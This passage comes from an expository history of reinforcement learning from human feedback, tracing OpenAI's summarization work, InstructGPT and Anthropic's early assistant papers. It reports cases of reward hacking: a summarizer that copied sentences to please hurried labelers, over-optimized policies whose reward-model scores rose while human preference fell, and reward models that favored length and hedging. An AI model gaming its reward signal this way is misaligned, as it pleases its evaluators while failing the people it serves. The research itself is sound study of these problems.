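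The summarization models used up to 60,000 comparisons. The table shows the share of texts for which at least two of the three labelers preferred the tuned model's summary to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no tuning | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 with supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
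| Same method, all labels collected beforehand | 64% | 65% |

The tuned model's summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time. A model of this size shouldn't have done that well, and Ziegler and colleagues call the result worrisome. The first three sentences of the source text beat the human summaries by a similar margin, and they beat the tuned model too. The tuned model did well because it copied whole sentences from the text, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news.

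The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. For the model tuned on human feedback, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. The supervised fine-tuned model got only 8 and 19 right, because it paraphrased and often got names or facts wrong.

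Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers found the human summaries accurate too and thought they captured the overall message better. OpenAI concluded that labelers who wanted to work quickly had learned to look for copied text and select it. The reward model had learned to reward what the labelers chose, which wasn't what the researchers wanted. The simulated gripper of 2017 had exposed the same weakness. Predicting the labelers' choices better would only have produced more copying. The percentages in the table have this problem too, because the judges came from the same pool of labelers that had trained the model.

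The copying was somewhat selective. The tuned model began with the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so". Untuned GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned anything subtle. Starting from a supervised model lowered copying to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news, but greatly reduced accuracy.

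### Online labels, and a bug overnight

Collecting labels during training mattered less than the Atari results had suggested. It made no difference on the style tasks. On summaries, the version with online labels won about 65% of the time, as the table shows (the paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 71%, for Reddit). Even this advantage is uncertain, because training runs varied a lot and human labels were too expensive to repeat each run several times. The KL penalty may explain why fixed labels did so well on the style tasks, since it kept the policy close to the kind of text that labelers had already judged.

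Online collection was also difficult to run. Scale had about 30 minutes to return each answer, and by the time its checks identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices had often been used to train the reward model. A bug in any part of the system could stop all of it. The researchers blamed the disappointing summaries on poor data quality, which this setup made worse. They planned to collect comparisons in large batches between training runs instead.

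A bug introduced while reorganizing the code flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored the outputs labelers would like least. A flipped reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. Labelers on the cheerfulness task were instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

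The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested letting labelers halt a run that was going wrong, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any assembly-line worker stop production.

### What came from outside

OpenAI took the KL penalty from earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues write that they use it "following" two papers by Natasha Jaques and her coauthors. The earlier one, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), trained neural networks to write melodies and design drug-like molecules. Jaques was at Google Brain and MIT, and her five coauthors were at Google Brain, Cambridge, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Université de Montréal.

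Their rewards came from programmed rules, such as those of music theory, and they didn't fully trust them. They wanted the network to follow the rules without losing what it had learned from real melodies, so they kept a frozen copy of the original and trained the new network to maximize

(average reward)/c − KL(new network, original)

Multiplying this by c doesn't change which network is best, and it gives the average of OpenAI's formula with c in place of β. Jaques's group in turn adapted the idea from an older branch of control theory. OpenAI added a learned reward, which needs such a safeguard at least as much as a programmed one does.

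The later paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), applied the idea to conversation. It describes work at MIT on chatbots that learn from people's reactions, without asking anyone for a rating. It appeared less than three months before OpenAI's paper. Brown was at Google Brain in late 2017, when Jaques also had an affiliation there, but no document connects the two, and the recorded route is through the published papers.

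*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), from the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany and Bar-Ilan University in Israel, came closer still to OpenAI's result. It started from a problem with ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Researchers often used ROUGE as the reward for training summarizers, but more than half of the news summaries that scored well on it were not good according to human raters.

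They trained a reward model on existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries. One version predicted the ratings directly, while another predicted which of two summaries had the higher rating, using the same formula as the 2017 paper. The pairwise version generally worked better. They used the reward model to train two summarizers by reinforcement learning. In a small test on 20 articles, summaries from a system trained this way had the higher human rating on 75% of the articles, compared with 15% for the same system trained on ROUGE.

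This work appeared in the same month as OpenAI's. Ziegler and colleagues call it concurrent and say it examines the reward model on news summaries in more detail than their own paper does. Böhm and colleagues don't cite the 2017 paper. They cite other studies from 2017 and 2018 on learning from human feedback in translation and summarization, so the Darmstadt group drew on a separate line of research. They expected the approach to work for translation and dialogue too.

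Reinforcement learning from a learned human reward therefore reached text without OpenAI. It is less certain that the version that later spread would have done so. The Darmstadt summarizers mostly learned which sentences to select from an article. One of them also rephrased the sentences, but reinforcement learning didn't train the part that wrote the text. OpenAI trained a whole pretrained language model with the KL penalty and built the reward model from the same network. Each of these pieces was public by mid-2019, and another lab could have combined them, but OpenAI had the advantage of its own language model, a contract with a labeling firm and people who had done this before.

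"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) shares three of its eight authors with the 2017 paper. A fourth, Irving, had worked on the 2018 Atari paper. Researchers inside OpenAI brought the core of the method from games to text themselves, but took the KL penalty from other papers. The acknowledgments also thank Leike, then still at DeepMind, for comments, so at least one person there knew the work closely.

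Ziegler and colleagues released code for training the reward model and the policy, some of the human labels, and tuned versions of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. According to the notes to OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences*, the code works only with labels that have already been collected, and OpenAI had tested it only on the smallest model. A lab that wanted to collect its own comparisons would have to build a system for doing so or hire someone who had built one. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* presents trlX, a later open-source library that packages the reinforcement learning stage of the 2019 paper so that researchers don't have to write it themselves.

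## 2020 to early 2022: OpenAI goes from summarization to InstructGPT

OpenAI's 2019 summarizer copied its sources because its labelers had rewarded copying. The researchers blamed the quality of their data, and in 2020 they changed how they collected it. Stiennon and colleagues kept the task of summarizing Reddit posts and most of the 2019 method, but they trained their labelers much more closely, stopped collecting labels while the model was training, and split one of the networks in two.

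The 2020 paper was largely a second attempt by the same people. Paul Christiano led the project within OpenAI's Reflection team. Six of the nine authors had co-written the 2017 or 2019 paper: Christiano, Dario Amodei, Nisan Stiennon, Daniel Ziegler, Jeffrey Wu and Alec Radford. Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss were new. Geoffrey Irving and Tom Brown, who had co-written the 2019 paper, were not authors this time, but the acknowledgments thank Irving for guidance on earlier versions and Brown for work on the pretrained models.

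### Labelers who agreed with the researchers

Before hiring a large group of labelers, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few people to do the same, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. They then wrote instructions for everyone else. New labelers went through paid training, and for some comparisons they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid by the hour, not by the comparison, which gave labelers less reason to take shortcuts.

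Labelers had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed, because someone who already knows the story can fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing. They then marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers see where labelers disagreed. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed difficult cases by video call.

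On one subset of comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In 2019, labelers had agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed among themselves, although the percentages from the two years aren't directly comparable because people in 2019 chose among four summaries instead of two. Across the reward model's whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues put labelers' agreement with researchers at about 73%. Where they could test it, taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. Throwing out the less certain labels made the reward model worse.

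The team now collected comparisons in large batches. After each batch, they could retrain the reward model on all the comparisons so far, train new policies, and sample summaries from those policies for labelers to compare. The first reward model trained on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on nearly 65,000. Most batches included some comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from an early supervised model. Labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant, which suggests that their standards did not drift the way they had in 2019.

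### Separate networks for the policy and its forecasts

PPO needs a value function as well as a policy. While the policy writes a summary, the value function predicts the reward that the finished summary will get. PPO then makes the policy's choices more likely if the reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower.

In OpenAI's 2019 work, one network served as both the policy, which writes the text, and the value function, which predicts the reward the text will receive. The value function's predictions are poor early in training, and correcting them changes parameters the policy also uses, which can damage what the model learned in pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for the value function and started it as a copy of the reward model, which could already score a finished summary. In a direct comparison, separate networks earned clearly more reward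 than a shared one.

Training now took more memory because each run had to hold the policy, the value network, the reward model and the frozen copy used for the KL penalty, all the same size. Reinforcement learning on the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for most of a year.

### Better than the posters' own summaries

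Labelers compared each model's summary of a Reddit post with the one the user had written for it. They preferred the summary from the smaller human-feedback model, with 1.3 billion parameters, 61% of the time. They preferred the summary from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, 43% of the time. The larger human-feedback model did better than both.

Part of the advantage came from length. The researchers had limited summaries to 24 to 48 tokens (word fragments), and the human-feedback models tended to write near the upper limit, where a summary can cover more of the post. To correct for this, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then calculated what the preference would be if the lengths were equal. The correction lowered the human-feedback models' scores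 by about five percentage points, leaving the larger one at about 65%.

The copying had also largely stopped. The larger model's summaries overlapped with the posts by 46% on a measure based on shared word pairs, slightly less than those of a supervised model of the same size. The smaller model still copied a little more than its supervised counterpart.

The users' summaries were a fairly low bar, though. Labelers gave only 23% of them the top score for overall quality, compared with 45% of the larger model's. Good human demonstrations might have taught a supervised model to do much better, but the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the team didn't have the resources to collect an equal number of demonstrations. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) later compared the two kinds of data on short passages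 from books, with the same trained labelers supplying both. A model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and about as many comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, and labelers produced comparisons three times as fast as demonstrations.

Labelers in 2019 had preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary of it, which looked like carelessness. The 2020 project used new, better-trained labelers, and they had the same preference. The researchers looked through 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which the labeler had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, often because it assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, the summary contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable, so at least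 some of the strange results of 2019 probably came from the news dataset.

### Too much optimization

Even with better labels, the reward model wasn't safe to optimize without limit. To find the limit, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones.

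Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. As the KL penalty weakened, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more, but labelers liked them less. Eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. One of these heavily optimized policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies behind the main results.

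DeepMind and OpenAI had seen the same thing on Atari games in 2018. On text, the KL penalty let the researchers choose a stopping point, but they couldn't use the reward model to find the right one because its predictions kept rising. They needed people to judge the outputs again.

The reward model had learned that longer summaries tend to win, and it favored length even where the shorter summary was better. To test it, labelers edited some summaries to improve them, and a second group of people compared the versions without knowing which one was the edit. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

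The team also tried a simpler way to use a reward model, called best-of-N: sample N summaries from the supervised model and keep the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change, and a formula gives the KL divergence of the result:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

With N at 64 this comes to about 3.2, and at 512 it is only 5.2. Best-of-N and PPO produced summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average reward, but PPO moved further from the supervised model to get there. After training, PPO takes less compute because the policy generates only one answer instead of N.

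### Christiano leaves and Leike arrives

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In OpenAI's announcement, *Organizational update*, Mira Murati, whose new role included safety, connected the work of aligning models with human preferences to products that people already used. Christiano left soon afterward. Under the forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one reader reported that Christiano had announced his departure, and another wondered what alignment research OpenAI still had. Someone replied that Jan Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team.

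In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) said Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, after four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modeling. Wiblin, in another interview with Leike, described him as OpenAI's head of alignment since 2021. In April 2021, Christiano wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* that he was working full-time on his new nonprofit.

The best evidence of the handover from Christiano to Leike is a footnote in which Wu and colleagues write that both men managed the team behind the book project. The paper came out in September 2021, several months after Christiano had left, so Leike took over work in progress. His staff already knew the method, since Wu, Ouyang, Ziegler, Stiennon and Lowe had all worked on the 2020 paper.

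### Books and web pages

The book project trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, which labelers couldn't be expected to read for every comparison. A program split the book into passages, and the model summarized each passage, then summarized the summaries until one was left. At each level, labelers judged a summary only against the text the model had been given, which might be a few pages or a set of shorter summaries. Judging against the whole book would have made each comparison cost at least 50 times as much. The design applied the idea behind DeepMind's 2018 example of helper agents summarizing the plot of a novel, and Christiano's related scheme of amplification. Wu and colleagues tested it on 40 popular books from 2020. People gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, but on average the summaries were much worse than human ones. Small misunderstandings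 could also carry over into higher-level summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand in a dance, but the model, given only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied human feedback to answering questions. GPT-3 answered questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" using a text-only web browser, in which it could search, follow links and quote passages. The model learned from about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. Its answers quoted the pages it had visited so that labelers could check the facts without researching the subject themselves, much as white lines had helped labelers judge a robot's grasp in 2017. The best system generated 64 answers and used the reward model to choose one. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time,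 and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Against the model trained only on demonstrations, this selection method won 68% of the time and reinforcement learning only 58%, so Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their main system.

### What customers asked for

Summaries, books and web answers were each a single task, but OpenAI was also selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which let customers use the model in their own software for many different tasks. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out, which was both an alignment problem and a defect in the product. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

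People gave ordinary GPT-3 few clear instructions, because they had learned to phrase their prompts as text for it to continue. So OpenAI's labelers had to write the first instructions themselves, basing some on uses that customers had described when applying for access. The researchers trained an early InstructGPT on demonstrations alone and offered it on the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Customers then typed in real instructions, which the researchers used to train the next version. Users saw a recurring notice that OpenAI might train on their data. The researchers excluded prompts from customers' finished products, took no more than 200 from any user, and filtered personal information out of the training set.

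The 13,000 demonstration prompts and 33,000 comparison prompts came from both labelers and customers. All 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers.

These prompts were quite different from the public datasets that other researchers used to teach models to follow instructions. About 57% of them asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, which are common in public datasets because a program can score the answers. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. InstructGPT had an advantage, since its training prompts came from other customers of the same service, but the test prompts represented the tasks people were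 paying for.

Other labs could read how OpenAI trained InstructGPT but couldn't repeat it, because OpenAI published samples of the models' outputs but not the customers' prompts or the labelers' rankings. OpenAI had released its summarization comparisons in 2020, and Nakano and colleagues released theirs for web answers. A lab that wanted the same kind of data for InstructGPT's tasks would need its own users or have to pay people to imitate them.

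### Rankings and a pretraining term

About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured how well they recognized harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with contractors who worked full-time.

Even if labelers had ranked only four answers to each of the 33,000 prompts, their rankings would have produced about 200,000 pairs. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model therefore trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfit within a single pass through the data. They fixed this by treating each ranking as one training example and averaging the usual log loss over its pairs. This also took less compute,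 because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

OpenAI trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, but used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value network, and using one would have required far more compute.

Reinforcement learning created a new problem. The policy got better at customers' requests but worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they worried about it because a developer might prefer a more capable model that nobody had aligned. Their solution was to keep some pretraining going during reinforcement learning. The full objective is

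average over the policy's answers of [r − β log(π/π_SFT)] + γ × average over pretraining text of log π

The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, as in 2019, and the frozen copy is the supervised fine-tuned model, π_SFT. The second part is larger when the policy still gives high probability to ordinary text from its pretraining data. The coefficient γ sets the weight of the second part, and when γ is zero the method is plain PPO.

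Raising the KL penalty, which seems simpler, greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the test scores. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, while pretraining text covers a much wider range. The added pretraining term reduced the drops in score on all the tests, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading comprehension tests.

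### A small model beats a large one

Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better when its prompt begins with examples of instructions and good answers, so Lowe and Diogo Almeida competed to find the best opening text, spending an hour each. Almeida won, based on the reward model's scores, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given his text.

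The people who judged these answers had also produced the training data, and the same overlap had been a weakness of the 2019 results. This time the researchers also hired a second group, who had supplied no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. The new group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did.

In tasks such as summarization, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction, and many more when the researchers asked for toxic text. This fits the training, in which labelers put helpfulness first, even though the paper's standard for a good model, taken from Anthropic, is that it be helpful, honest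 and harmless. The researchers left the question of when the model should refuse for later.

Some of InstructGPT's remaining faults may have come from the labeling instructions. The researchers asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed several factors and possible outcomes. Labelers had been told to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model therefore learned to favor hedging even when the answer is obvious.

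Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. This gave companies a reason to use RLHF even if they had no interest in the long-term safety problems that had motivated it.

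The customers and labelers also determined what "better" meant. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, not to human values in general. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers. The prompts reflected what customers wanted, which isn't always good for the people who use their products. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, so it leaned toward people they knew. The researchers don't claim that any of these groups was the right one to decide.

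### What Leike added

Leike and Lowe were the team leads on InstructGPT, but OpenAI already had the 2020 training recipe, experienced labelers and GPT-3 when Leike arrived. The paper follows OpenAI's own earlier work. Christiano is one of its primary authors even though he left OpenAI more than a year before it came out, which suggests that an important part of the work began under him.

This continuity is greater than the overlap of five authors out of 20 suggests. That count excludes John Schulman, first author of the paper that introduced PPO, and Alex Ray, whom OpenAI credited in its 2017 announcement.

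One idea in the InstructGPT paper comes from Leike's time at DeepMind. Ouyang and colleagues define alignment as acting as the user intends, and they cite the 2018 plan for reward modeling, of which Leike was the first author. OpenAI researchers already knew of the plan before he joined, since Stiennon and colleagues had cited it in 2020.

In early 2021 the team lacked a leader. Amodei and Christiano had both left. Leike was one of very few people outside OpenAI who had worked on the method since 2017, so he could run the project without first learning the subject. The group might well have finished InstructGPT under Lowe alone, and no public account separates the two leads' contributions. MATS's *Jan Leike*, a short biography, says he "prototyped" RLHF at DeepMind but says only that he was involved in developing InstructGPT.

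The same biography says that he developed OpenAI's approach to alignment research, where his influence is easier to see. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* calls RLHF the company's main technique for aligning its deployed language models. The next step in the plan was to train AI systems to help people evaluate other systems, as Leike had proposed at DeepMind. OpenAI also wrote that it wanted every developer of artificial general intelligence to use the best alignment techniques available, which would include its competitors.

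## 2021 to 2022: former OpenAI staff rebuild the method at Anthropic

While OpenAI was developing InstructGPT, some of its former employees built a similar assistant at a new company, Anthropic, and described the work in two papers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested several parts of the method without reinforcement learning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then used the whole method.

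### Who left, and why they wanted large models

OpenAI (2020) announced on December 29 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". Daniela Amodei, his sister and Anthropic's president, told the Future of Life Institute that seven people moved over together at the start of 2021. The AI Business headline *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* gives a higher number, perhaps because it counts people who followed in the next few months.

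Few of the former OpenAI staff at Anthropic had worked on learning from preferences. Dario Amodei had co-written the 2017 paper, the 2018 Atari paper and OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers. Tom Brown had co-written the 2017 and 2019 papers. Amanda Askell co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so she had presumably worked on that project before she left OpenAI. Still, when Anthropic (2021) announced its $124 million funding round that May, it listed "Learning from Human Preferences" among the team's earlier research, along with GPT-3 and scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow.

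The founders saw these subjects as connected. In the filmed conversation Anthropic published, one of them says RLHF on top of language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since the earlier models weren't smart enough for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* gives the same account, in which RLHF didn't work on models the size of GPT-1. The founders were recalling this years later, and people who run a safety company have a reason to remember GPT-3 as a safety project. But their account isn't just hindsight, because OpenAI gave safety as its reason for applying human feedback to GPT-2 in 2019.

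Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the group had been making this bet on scaling and safety inside OpenAI, and wanted an organization that did nothing else. He described a large model as infrastructure, like a computing cluster, that starts out blank and that later training can take in a good or bad direction. The group needed large models because abilities can appear suddenly with size. In his example, a model with 5 billion parameters always fails to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion gets the sum right 70% or 80% of the time. If safety problems appear just as suddenly, studying small models won't reveal them.

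### Helpful, honest and harmless

Askell and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless", a definition Askell developed. The group chose these words because they are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want from an assistant.

A helpful assistant attempts the task, keeps its answer short and asks for details when it needs them. If someone asks how to build a website in assembly language, it might suggest another approach. An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt, so that it is correct 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. It also doesn't imply that it has abilities it lacks, such as booking a flight. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory text, politely refuses to help build a bomb, and ideally notices when someone has disguised such a request.

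The criteria can conflict, most obviously when one person wants help hurting another. Askell and colleagues accepted that all three are partly subjective and said that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how they are defined. They said honesty arguably follows from the other two, because people value it, but listed it separately because it deserves particular attention. They also considered a fourth word, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and follows instructions as people intended.

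### A prompt the model no longer needs

Their simplest technique was a prompt of about 4,600 words, written by Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan. It contains 14 fictional conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. When the researchers put it before a request, a pretrained model responded in the same style. The assistant never refuses anything in these conversations, but the models still often avoided harmful behavior.

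Such a long prompt takes up space and computing time with every request. Training the model on the 14 conversations would avoid this, but it would teach the model something different. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its prompt, a model predicts 64 next. Training on the list teaches the model only that such lists are common, so it doesn't immediately predict 64.

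Their solution, context distillation, trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. The researchers take a large amount of unrelated text, put the prompt in front of it, and record the probabilities that the original model gives to each next token. A copy of the model then reads the same text without the prompt and trains to match those probabilities. It minimizes

L = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

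where C is the prompt, X is the other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the copy. For the 2022 models, Bai and colleagues stored only the 50 most likely tokens at each position and one combined probability for all the rest.

The distilled model performed almost as well as the model with the full prompt, which labelers preferred about 53% of the time in a direct comparison. Anthropic later used the distilled model as its starting point for reinforcement learning, so it needed only 14 invented conversations for a step where OpenAI had used about 13,000 prompts with answers from labelers.

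### When rankings beat imitation

Askell and colleagues also studied when a reward model, which they call a "preference model", is worth training. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters in two ways on the same data. Some learned to imitate the better text in each pair, while others learned to score each text, using the usual log loss for the Bradley–Terry rule. They then tested how well each kind of model could pick out good texts.

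The reward models did far better than imitation on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as the summary comparisons that OpenAI had released in 2020, and they often improved faster with size. The two methods performed about equally on tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. A likely reason is that when quality varies, imitation has to either use only the very best examples, which are few, or copy a lot of mediocre ones.

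The result for right-or-wrong tasks is less certain. Experiments on math problems, using thousands of times less data, had favored a model trained to check answers. Askell and colleagues point out that their own code models had already been trained on a lot of Python, which made imitation unusually strong.

The ranked tasks matter more for RLHF because most requests to an assistant have better and worse answers rather than a single correct one. Askell and colleagues also expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in step with the reward model, since a policy can hardly learn to produce good answers if the reward model doesn't score them above bad ones.

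### Practicing on Reddit and Wikipedia

Good comparisons are expensive, so the group looked for free ones. Votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit show which answers and comments people liked, and when a Wikipedia editor reverts vandalism, the restored version is presumably the better one. Preference model pretraining trains the reward model on millions of such pairs, after ordinary pretraining and before any training on comparisons from labelers.

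This helped even when the free data had little to do with the final task, such as when a model trained on Stack Exchange answers moved to summaries. The benefit was clearest for models with more than about a billion parameters and for small sets of comparisons, such as 500 pairs.

The researchers also found, to the surprise of some of them, that it was better to throw away the ranking at this stage. Suppose voters preferred answer A to answer B. The researchers turned this into two separate exercises:

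- "good: A" should score higher than "bad: A"
- "bad: B" should score higher than "good: B"

Models first trained with this version were, on average, about five percentage points more accurate after training on 500 comparisons than models first trained on ordinary ranked pairs. With 5,000 comparisons, the gap was two points. Askell and colleagues suggest that ranked pairs teach the model one fixed ordering of texts, which it has to unlearn if the next task orders them differently. A small experiment with artificial data supported this explanation.

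### Labelers who talked to the model

Anthropic's labelers held conversations with the model, whereas OpenAI's compared answers to prompts already written. At each turn, an Anthropic labeler wrote a message, saw two responses, and chose one to continue from. Bai and colleagues collected two datasets this way. For helpfulness, labelers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response.

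| Model in the conversation | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several answers (usually 16), chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | none |

OpenAI had concluded from its 2019 experience that it should screen labelers by how often they agreed with its researchers. Anthropic, which didn't screen for agreement, recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork, identified the roughly 20 who had produced about 80% of the data, and judged them mainly on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. Labelers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be as good a use of money as a smaller, carefully checked one.

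The labelers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 73% or more in OpenAI's summarization project, though conversations may be harder to judge than summaries. But the largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the labelers did, on the same sample of about 320 comparisons. One would expect this if many of the labelers' errors were random and cancelled out in training.

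Some errors were systematic. Anthropic told labelers that "lying isn't helpful", but the labelers often preferred responses with broken web links. The reward model could be wrong about honesty too. Anthropic's researchers wrote a test example in which someone asks how US presidential elections work, and the reward model scored a fluent answer that gave the total number of electors as 270 (it is 538) far above one that admitted not knowing.

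### A shorter recipe than InstructGPT's

Bai and colleagues described how their method differed from InstructGPT. They skipped the supervised stage, in which the model learns to imitate labelers' answers, and applied reinforcement learning directly to the distilled model. Their reward models had up to 52 billion parameters, while OpenAI's had no more than 6 billion. They also didn't mix pretraining text into reinforcement learning. In their view, the only essential steps are collecting feedback, training a reward model and running RLHF.

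They kept PPO and the KL penalty, but made the penalty very weak:

R = r − 0.001 × KL

The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of 0.1 moves the predicted preference from 50% to only 52.5%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

Reinforcement learning also needs many prompts, and Anthropic lacked OpenAI's supply of real customer requests. Its researchers took 137,000 prompts from the labelers' conversations and had a large language model write another 369,000 by showing it about ten good examples at a time. The model-written prompts worked about as well as the labelers' own.

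### New models every week

To keep the reward model reliable as the answers improved, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could and had labelers talk to it and compare its answers. They added these comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this process roughly weekly for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so they offered labelers several versions of the model at once to keep the data varied.

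Anthropic's researchers called their repeated rounds of training "online", but noted that other researchers use the word differently. Each round started with newly trained models, whereas the 2017 system updated one reward model continuously while the agent was learning. Anthropic's schedule was closer to the batches OpenAI had adopted in 2020.

The final models had more data and better settings than earlier ones, so the researchers ran a fairer test of the weekly rounds. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons made with the distilled model, and another on the same number split equally among the three kinds of model in the table. Labelers clearly preferred the second policy. It had learned partly from answers improved by the reward model's selection, so the weekly rounds don't account for all of the advantage.

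Labelers also preferred the final model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues treat this result cautiously because they thought many of the writers' questions were easy.

### Overfitting and a square root

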